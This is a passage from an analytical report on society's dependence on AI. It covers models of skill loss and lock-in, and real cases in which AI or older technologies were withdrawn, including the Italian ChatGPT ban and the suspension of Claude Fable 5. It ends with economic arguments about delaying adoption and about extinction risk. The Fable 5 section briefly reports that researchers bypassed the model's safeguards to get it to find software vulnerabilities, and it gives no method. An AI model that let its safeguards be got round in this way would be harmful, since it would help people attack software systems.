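Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from how long people stick with one way of working and how quickly an unpractised skill fades. Earlier research puts the half-life of unpractised cognitive skills at weeks to months. But Lambiotte's result suggests this would be the wrong measurement for predicting a return to working without AI, unless people relearn skills as quickly as they forget them.

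The two models also reach different conclusions about AI tools that preserve skill, because they assume the tools work differently. In Lambiotte's model, the tools slow the decline but skill still ends at zero, so the return threshold doesn't change. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, the tools stop skill from falling below some minimum, which can remove lock-in altogether. If AI users always kept half their skill, Frigerio and colleagues' formula without crowding gives a return threshold of 0.64 at ρ = 0.4, up from 0.29. A tool that gives its users regular practice might achieve this, but merely slowing their forgetting would not.

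More varied AI output can make it harder for a population to return to not using AI, because it reduces crowding. In one example, it lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely changes the adoption threshold.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They argue that a society that has handed a skill over to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. In their model, people's capability H changes at the rate

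dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is the learning rate and β is now the forgetting rate. People delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. Once capability is zero and people delegate everything, no decline in the AI's quality is enough to bring them back.

In Park and colleagues' simulations, better AI can leave people much less capable. People kept 59% of their capability when AI was 85% as capable as a human expert, 16% when it was 90% as capable, and 5% when it was 95% as capable. Park and colleagues estimate real AI's capability by dividing its scores on three exams and a coding test by human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 96% in April 2025. However, test scores are a weak guide to how much work AI can take over, and Park and colleagues call the 85% threshold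 a hypothesis.

Most of the difference from Lambiotte's model comes from the factor (H + 0.01). It makes learning roughly proportional to existing skill, so people with almost no skill learn very slowly, whereas in Lambiotte's model beginners learn fastest. The table shows how long recovery takes under each rule if AI disappears and everyone starts with no skill, using Park and colleagues' learning rate of 0.05 for both.

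| Skill regained | Beginners learn fastest | Learning depends on existing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 time units | 50 time units |
| 50% | 14 time units | 92 time units |
| 90% | 46 time units | 135 time units |

The slow start to relearning prevents a voluntary return. In Lambiotte's calculation, people give up after two weeks on average, which is long enough to regain some skill under his rule but almost none under Park and colleagues' rule. Using the latter rule in the weak-selection calculation lowers the return threshold from 0.29 to about 0.007, so people would go back only if AI were nearly worthless. The much stronger claim of irreversibility therefore comes mainly from an assumption about how people relearn.

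Even with that assumption, the claim about centuries doesn't follow. Park and colleagues' supplement gives about 2,000 time units for recovering half of a lost skill, but their equation gives 92, and their own sensitivity analysis gives 78 or less. The larger number seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start. If people relearn and forget at the same basic rate, the equation implies that recovering half the skill takes no longer than the period of full delegation did. When they fitted their model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, the learning rate was about three times the forgetting rate, which would make recovery even quicker.

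Which relearning rule is more realistic probably depends on who is learning. A retired claims assessor who comes back to work has old knowledge to build on, and a trainee can learn from colleagues and manuals, so Lambiotte's rule seems more realistic for both. If no one can do the job any more and the training courses have closed, the first few learners could learn very slowly, as in Park and colleagues' model. Park and colleagues replace the 0.01 with a larger number when people or institutions retain more of what they knew. At 0.25, their figure for individuals, the return threshold would be about 0.12. That is still well below 0.29, but AI would no longer have to be almost worthless for people to stop using it.

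Park and colleagues also tested compulsory practice. With AI at 90% of human capability, one AI-free day in five raised the capability people kept from 16% to 31%, and two days in five raised it to 53%. Unpredictable AI failures had a similar effect because they forced people to do the work themselves.

### What the models leave out

None of these models is a forecast. Lambiotte did not fit his model to data, and the five-week figure is only an illustration. Park and colleagues fitted theirs to several studies, including the fall in detection rates at the Polish clinics, but those studies measured losses, not recoveries. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not their predictions of sudden collapse or irreversibility. Frigerio and colleagues list other models with tipping points, including one of a single user and one in which AI use spreads socially.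 The agreement among these models is weak evidence that real populations have tipping points, because the models all assume that people lose skills by using AI.

Lambiotte's main model also assumes that AI is equally useful to everyone. Real users often need skill to direct AI and catch its mistakes. When he changed the model so that skilled AI users earned more, lock-in became less likely. In one version, the width of the range of b in which both ways of working could persist fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

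The models leave out employers, schools and governments, which could end a lock-in that individuals in the model can't escape on their own. Suppose everyone depends on AI at b = 0.6 and a government bans it for five weeks. Under Lambiotte's learning rule, people's skill would reach 0.63. When AI became available again, using it would yield less than unaided work, so most people would have no reason to go back to it. A short, coordinated ban could therefore undo the lock-in, but if skills took years to relearn, the ban would have to last for years.

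Lock-in also doesn't explain continued AI use when b stays above 1. AI then yields more than even expert unaided work, so a population that had kept all its skills would use it too. In that case, skill erosion would matter mainly if AI became unavailable. While relearning, each person would lose the equivalent of five weeks of expert work under Lambiotte's five-week rule, or about 23 weeks if learning depended on existing skill, as Park and colleagues assume.

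## Cases in which AI or another technology was withdrawn

The models of lock-in depend on assumptions about how people would behave if they gave up AI. Cases in which a technology was actually withdrawn are more direct evidence of what people lose by giving it up, how long that takes and whether they later go back to it.

Withdrawals of AI so far have been short or partial, and users could switch to another AI model. None took all AI away from people who had relied on it for years. Withdrawals of older technologies have lasted longer, but the famous ones mostly succeeded. A list that leaves out failures, such as the US ban on alcohol, which ended after 13 years, makes reversal look easier than it is.

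### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the chatbot. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to measure its effect on programmers' productivity. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began.

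The ban had no significant effect on overall output, but Italian users' chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third. Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and projects accepted more of their changes, but the effect then shrank.

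Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave novices answers they could not tell were wrong, though it may simply have distracted them. Either way, the result is probably weak evidence about today's much better models. It also depends on a crude measure of experience, since they counted anyone whose GitHub account dated from 2017 or later as less experienced.

The ban was also easy to get around. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped in Italy. Rival chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were still available. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost skills by using it. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one new chatbot for a few days, among people who had several ways to replace it.

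### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three years later, a US government order briefly took a far more capable model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

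The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that this did not justify recalling the model, because other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Access returned the next day, 19 days after it had stopped. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

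*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment. It followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 for at least one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) during the model's first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. They kept opening pull requests at about the same rate, averaging 5.0 a day each during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after its return. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that were merged, or added to the project, within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3.

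This doesn't rule out a real loss. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of these programmers' pull requests were already merged into the project within a week, so a better model could raise that share by at most 7 points. A gain of 4.3 points would more than halve the share not merged within a week. In a sample of pull requests, the programmers also merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge shows that the author was satisfied but is weak evidence that the code was good. The steady number of pull requests is more reassuring, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for it.

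Hua also found no increase in merges after five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models. One explanation is that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. If so, going back one model would have little effect on their output at present. Hua's results don't show whether giving up AI entirely would also have little effect, because these programmers used AI throughout. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to reorganise their work around it.

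After the suspension, 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5, down from 82% in its first three days. This drop is weak evidence that people lost interest, because Hua selected the group for having used Fable 5 in those three days, so the first figure was bound to be high. The terms of the return also discouraged use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and needed separate usage credits after that. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

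### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US defence department had much more trouble replacing Claude. Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The two sides later fell out because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

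CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and contractors the same time to stop using them in defence work. The Pentagon would consider exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative.

By then Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

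Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports resistance from users, some of whom delayed the change while others prepared to go back to Claude in case the dispute ended. One official said staff were now using Excel to do some of Claude's former work by hand, such as searching large datasets. The head of a contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and include no measure of how much productivity the department lost.

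The department moved faster than the contractor had estimated but missed its own deadline. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that nine days later the department still had classified work to move. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

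The department had come to depend on Claude within about eight months of the contract, and it needed roughly seven months to replace it, even though rival models were available. By contrast, KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the department's contractor Lockheed Martin as expecting "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Collingridge recommended this kind of precaution, but it would not protect a company that had to stop using AI altogether.

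### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

OpenAI also planned to withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, but never did. Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and proposed to end access on 12 November. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Musk had admitted in court that xAI, another of his companies, had trained its models on OpenAI's output.

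Cursor's users would probably have coped with losing OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) cites Cursor's co-founder as saying that those models handled about 5% of user traffic. Cursor had an interest in making the loss sound small, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), users could pay OpenAI directly for some features, install OpenAI's own coding extension or switch to another company's model. Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

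OpenAI did not cut off access at the deadline. It extended access temporarily and announced a new agreement on 2 December, with stronger rules on how SpaceX may use its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. (Grok Build is Cursor's new name.) The episode therefore provides no evidence about the harm a withdrawal would cause, but it shows that a company can drop an announced withdrawal when it gets better terms.

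AI companies also routinely withdraw old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that on 11 December 2026 GPT-5 and o3 would stop working for software that calls them. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that versions customers had customized would stop on the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, though a cheaper model may do for simple work. If the insurer's old claims model ran on OpenAI's computers, the insurer would eventually have to replace it, but with a newer AI model rather than with claims assessors.

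### Three older reversals

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, is probably the most successful example. In the 1980s, manufacturers around the world used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production. They later replaced the cuts with a ban, which took effect for most uses in 1996 in rich countries and in 2010 in developing ones. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

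Phasing out CFCs was easier than it sounds, for several reasons. A small number of chemical companies produced most CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Most importantly, people depended on refrigeration, not on CFCs themselves, and other chemicals could do the same job. Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut them too.

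Germany's exit from nuclear power was expensive and took more than 20 years. The government and the country's utilities agreed on a phase-out around 2000, when reactors supplied roughly 30% of Germany's electricity. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors closed that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

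Germany succeeded in giving up nuclear power after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants to model how the plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this was the cost of early deaths from air pollution, and much of the harm fell on people who lived near coal plants.

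School phone bans are the closest of the three cases to everyday AI use. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, cites them to argue that people can do more than adapt to a new technology. He writes that smartphones and social media seemed to be a fact of life until evidence of harm to teenagers emerged and American school districts began to ban phones.

School phone bans are good evidence that institutions can restrict a technology after almost everyone has adopted it. A single school can impose a ban within weeks, and its pupils can go back to paper or use the school's computers. But the bans only restrict where pupils use phones, and pupils still own them. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) studied 30 English schools and found that pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones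 less during the school day but not significantly less overall. Bans can also be temporary. New York City lifted one in 2015, and the state imposed a new one ten years later.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Dependence at the start | Substitute | Who had to agree | Time taken | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Low, after four months | Other AI tools | One regulator | Immediate | Access returned after about four weeks |
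| Claude Fable 5 | Very low, after three days | Older Claude models | One government | Same day | Access returned after 19 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | High in some classified systems | Rival AI models and some manual work | One department | About seven months | A court upheld the ban |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | Low, about 5% of traffic | Other AI models | One supplier | Never took effect | New agreement |
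| CFCs | High, worldwide | Other chemicals | 24 countries at first, then all | 9 years in rich countries, 23 in developing ones | Production nearly ended |
| Nuclear power in Germany | High, about 30% of electricity | Coal, imports and renewable energy | One government and a few utilities | 23 years | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Phones in schools | Widespread habit, but lessons rarely needed them | Paper and school computers | One school, district or government | Weeks to months | Use continued outside school |

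A good substitute seems to matter more than low dependence. The world depended heavily on CFCs and gave them up at a modest cost because other chemicals did the same job. Germany also depended heavily on nuclear power and gave it up, but the replacement was dirtier and the cost was much higher. The Pentagon had substitutes that could do similar work, and most of its difficulty was in moving systems to them and certifying the results.

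A single regulator, government or company could start or end a withdrawal quickly. Italy's regulator, the US government and OpenAI all reversed their decisions within about three months. The CFC ban took years because many countries had to agree, but no single government could then cancel it. Germany's phase-out was in between, since the government reversed it in 2010 but restored it after the next crisis.

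The two reversals that ended a widely used technology also took long enough for people to replace equipment as it wore out or build alternatives. Ending a widely used AI technology might need a similar transition, although software is quicker to replace than a power station.

Seven cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matter most, and the decision-makers had different aims. Italy's regulator wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, and the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms. Neither was trying to use less AI, so ChatGPT's return to Italy and the arrival of OpenAI's models at the Pentagon don't count as failures to give it up.

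### Substitutes for AI and the people who could replace it

In all four AI cases, the main substitute was another AI model, so dependence on AI stayed the same. This is like replacing a CFC with a different coolant. If society gave up AI altogether in some kind of work, the substitute would usually be people or older software. That would be more like Germany replacing its nuclear reactors with a more expensive source of power.

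The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel are the only example in these cases of people taking work back from AI. The work was slower in Excel, but they could do it because they or their colleagues had done it without Claude a year earlier. Programmers in Italy were in an even better position, since ChatGPT had existed for only four months.

The AI cases therefore suggest that withdrawal is fairly easy while people still remember how they worked before. They provide almost no evidence about a workforce that has used AI for ten years, or one that has never worked without it. If a government banned all AI models, the insurer could not hire trained assessors as quickly as the Pentagon could buy a replacement model from OpenAI.

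Employers could find out how large this problem is by having one team at a time work without AI for a week each year. They would learn which tasks people could still do and how much slower they were. A planned test would also avoid a weakness of the Fable 5 and Italian cases, where researchers had to rely on whatever data was public. A week would be too short, however, to show how quickly people relearn a lost skill.

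### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it publishes the weights, the numbers that result from training, and anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model. The developer can remove the files from its website and stop supporting the model, but it can't delete copies that other people have already made. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends open models to readers who want to avoid forced changes, because a model on the user's own server "never gets retired".

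Governments can still restrict how organisations use AI models. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives recommends banning Chinese AI models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Companies that need federal contracts have a strong reason to obey such a ban, but criminals and foreign companies do not.

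Even a company that wants to comply may struggle to identify what it has to remove. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Deleting Kimi K2.5 from Cursor's computers would leave Composer 2 running. A rule that also covered models derived from a withdrawn model would require records of what each model was built on.

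CFCs already in the air could not be recalled either, but the ban worked because factories stopped making more and the gas slowly breaks down. A model's files do not, and copying them costs almost nothing. Use of an old model may still fall as better ones appear, and the largest models need expensive computers that a government could try to control. Neither would remove existing copies, though, and a determined user could keep running an old model for as long as suitable computers were available.

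This permanence is an advantage for a single organisation. A hospital with its own copy of a model can't lose it in a dispute between the developer and a government, as Fable 5's users did. It can return to unaided work at its own pace, or keep the model as a fallback. Open weights therefore make an organisation less dependent on any one AI company, but they also make it much harder for society to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. To keep the option of a complete withdrawal, a government would have to act before the developer publishes the weights.

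## Economic arguments for and against slowing or reversing adoption

A government that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights gives up the model's benefits before anyone knows whether it would have done harm. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, starting with whether to build on wild land.

### The value of waiting

A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it later, when it knows more about what the land is worth, but it can't undo the decision once it has built. Arrow and Fisher, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), and Henry, in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty" (1974), showed that waiting therefore has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists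 only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to undo and delay brings new information, but it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose that adopting AI yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it proves harmful in the second. Society then loses the second gain and either bears damage of 60 or pays a cost k to reverse the adoption, whichever is less. Adopting now is worth

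10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × min(60, k) = 18 − 0.2 × min(60, k).

If society instead waits one period, learns whether AI is harmful and adopts it only if safe, its payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

| Cost of reversing (k) | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 or more | 6 | 8 |

Adopting now is the better choice only if reversal costs less than 50. These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If reversal is impossible, adopting now is better if the chance of harm is below one in six.

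The example also shows how much it is worth to follow Collingridge's advice and keep the cost of control low. Cutting the cost of reversal from 60 to 20 raises the value of the best choice from 8 to 14, so society should be willing to pay up to 6 in advance for that cut. An insurer could make the same calculation before laying off its claims assessors.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

The example assumes that society discovers the harm by waiting. Gans (2025) objects in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that regulators learn about many harms only when people use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. In such cases, he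 argues, faster adoption brings the benefits and exposes the harms sooner.

If society learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble one period later, with one period less to enjoy the gains. If adoption is irreversible, adopting then is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so a society that waited would never adopt and would get nothing, whereas adopting now is worth 6. If reversal costs little enough to make late adoption worthwhile, adopting now is worth exactly 10 more than waiting. Immediate adoption is therefore better at every cost of reversal.

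Laboratory tests presumably reveal some harms and miss others. In the irreversible case, waiting is better than adopting now only if it would reveal a real harm more than five times in six, assuming no false alarms. That is a demanding standard for a test of how AI will affect schools or hiring.

Society could also adopt on a small scale first. Suppose a tenth of it adopts AI in the first period, and this reveals as much as full adoption would. The trial yields 1, risks a tenth of the damage and allows everyone else to decide with full knowledge:

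1 + 8 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8.

This is nearly as good as waiting when waiting reveals everything, and better than adopting everywhere at once.

But small trials miss harms that depend on scale. In Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, Gans discusses leaded petrol and Freon, two inventions by Thomas Midgley that governments later banned. A town that tried out Freon refrigerators would have learned nothing about the ozone layer, because the damage came from the total amount in the air. Some effects of AI may also depend on scale. A trial could show whether individual programmers lose their skills, but if only a tenth of firms stopped hiring juniors, the other firms would keep training them and no shortage of experienced programmers would appear.

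People also have to look for harms to learn from use, as the lack of data on relearning shows. Gans's argument is stronger when adoption is reversible, so it applies best to places like the letting agency and least well to places like the insurer, which already depends heavily on AI.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study adoption across several sectors when society learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that the best path is gradual and usually starts slowly before speeding up. They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

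This can happen in a variation on the worked example where the possible damage is 40 and reversal is impossible. Adopting now is worth 10 + 8 − 8 = 10, which beats waiting at 8. If the technology becomes twice as productive by the second period, both the later gain and the possible damage double. Adopting now is still worth 10, but waiting is worth 16. The faster the technology improves, the smaller the benefit of starting early is relative to the later stakes.

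This result holds only if learning does not depend on adoption, which is the assumption Gans questions, and if damage grows with productivity. The second condition is plausible for cyberattacks, since a better model can break into more systems, but less so for cheating in school exams, for which an older model is already good enough.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* presents a model in which private firms adopt a new technology too fast when others bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, so the model supports restricting particular uses more than slowing adoption uniformly.

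### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has studied a much larger risk, that of extinction. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he says AI could be more important than electricity or the internet but potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. A Markus' Academy (2025) summary of a lecture he gave describes two models in which a planner makes this choice for everyone.

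The main trade-off fits in one formula. Suppose society uses AI for T years and then stops, keeping the higher income. AI adds g to income growth each year and carries an annual risk δ of killing everyone. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, the result is worth

e^(−δT) × (6 + gT).

The first factor is the chance of survival. The 6 means that a year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's consumption, and gT is the value of the extra income. The best stopping time depends heavily on the assumptions:

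| Growth from AI | Annual risk of extinction | Value of extra income | Best period of use | Chance of surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Each doubling counts equally | 40 years | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | Each doubling counts equally | None | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | Each doubling counts equally | None | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | Falls quickly | 4.5 years | 96% |

In the first row, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for incomes about 55 times as high. If the annual risk doubles, the best choice is to use no AI at all. In the last row, the value of a year of life cannot rise above 7 however high incomes get, so people soon have little to gain from more income.

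Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, so a government can't use the formula to decide what to do. But the formula shows which disagreements matter. For example, two people who agree about the risk can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much people benefit from a very high income.

In Jones's richer model, AI can save lives as well as raise incomes, so the planner accepts considerably more risk. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The conclusions about pauses are also fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that builds on Jones's model, corrected an error in its code, and some of the best pauses then turned out to be longer than zero.

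The formula assumes that society can stop using AI at the best moment and keep everything it has gained. After 40 years of use, few people would remember how to work without AI. If stopping were impossible, the risk would continue, and a planner who knew this would be more reluctant to start.

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides by Jones (2025), lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend. US cost-benefit analyses commonly value a life on the order of $10 million. At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. Even a costly safety programme could therefore be worthwhile if it worked, and it might let society keep the growth from AI.

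### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay can be deadly because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could greatly extend human life. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom as saying "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in reply to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it.

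He counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below

1 − 40/400 = 90%.

This is why he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His models also allow for placing less value on distant years, changes in the quality of life, and diminishing returns to a longer life. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best delay further.

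The same reasoning can justify a pause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence built today had an 80% chance of going well, waiting a year would increase the expected number of survivors among people now alive if it raised that chance to more than

0.80 / 0.9925 ≈ 80.6%.

Safety research would therefore have to cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points in that year to justify the delay. Further delay is no longer worthwhile once progress falls below that rate. For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes sense if researchers learn most once they have a system to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

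The largest objection concerns people not yet born. If they count equally, extinction would destroy far more than one generation's remaining years, and a small reduction in risk could be worth a delay of decades. Bostrom says in the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that he had planned an analysis from this wider point of view but set it aside. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Voters and governments usually give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, so Bostrom's narrower view is not unusual in politics, but governments also rarely accept high odds of killing the current population.

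His argument applies to frontier development but has very little bearing on most adoption. Nobody dies because a bank waits a year to install a chatbot. Lives lost to delay would count against restricting AI in schools or offices only if someone showed that those uses fund medical progress or speed it up.

### Automation that leaves later generations poorer

AI could also reduce living standards without any catastrophe. *Robots Are Us*, a working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015, revised 2018), describes an economy in which a technological breakthrough first raises national income by 7.8% but eventually leaves it 4.2% lower than at the start.

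Programmers in the model write code, and companies combine it with physical capital to make goods. Other workers provide services. Each generation works when young, saves part of its income, and spends everything in old age. The breakthrough raises the share of code that survives from one period to the next from zero to 70%. A period is roughly 30 to 40 years.

Code that lasts longer is worth more, so programmers' pay rises and more people start programming. But old code accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with what earlier programmers wrote. Wages then fall, so young people save less and companies have less capital to use with the code. The outcome depends largely on how much people save.

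| Change from the start | Young people save 20% | Young people save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

In the first case, people who are young when the breakthrough comes are 14.2% better off over their lives, while people born in the long run are 16.5% worse off. The generation that decides whether to adopt the technology therefore has a strong incentive to do so.

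In a popular version of this worry, machines will make more than people can afford to buy. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, traces this version to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. In *Robots Are Us*, the problem is instead a shortage of saving. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, stresses that the generations in the model are selfish. If parents left enough to their children, the capital would not disappear. A saving rate of 85% is unrealistic, but real economies also have bequests, company savings and foreign investors, which the model leaves out. Kotlikoff says that journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural.

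The paper is also a poor argument for withdrawing AI. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, whereas blunt measures such as restricting the supply of labour can make it worse. If they are right, a government could keep the technology, but it should tax the people who gain and help young people save.

### What delay or withdrawal would give up

Estimates of the income at stake vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, presents three scenarios for the US to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the middle one, AI makes GDP 8% higher by 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median American in the paper's survey gave answers close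 to the middle scenario.

If that 8% built up evenly over four years, a one-year delay would lower GDP by about 2% during that time, or roughly $620 billion a year. Other forecasters expect less. The median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is 2.5% annual growth, half a point above the usual medium-run baseline, or about 4% if AI progress is rapid. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* argues that even doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%, because those sectors make up about a fifth of the US and British economies.

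Very little of this gain has clearly arrived. Luck reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that US productivity grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms worked their existing staff and equipment. A long delay would therefore mostly mean losing gains that nobody has yet measured.

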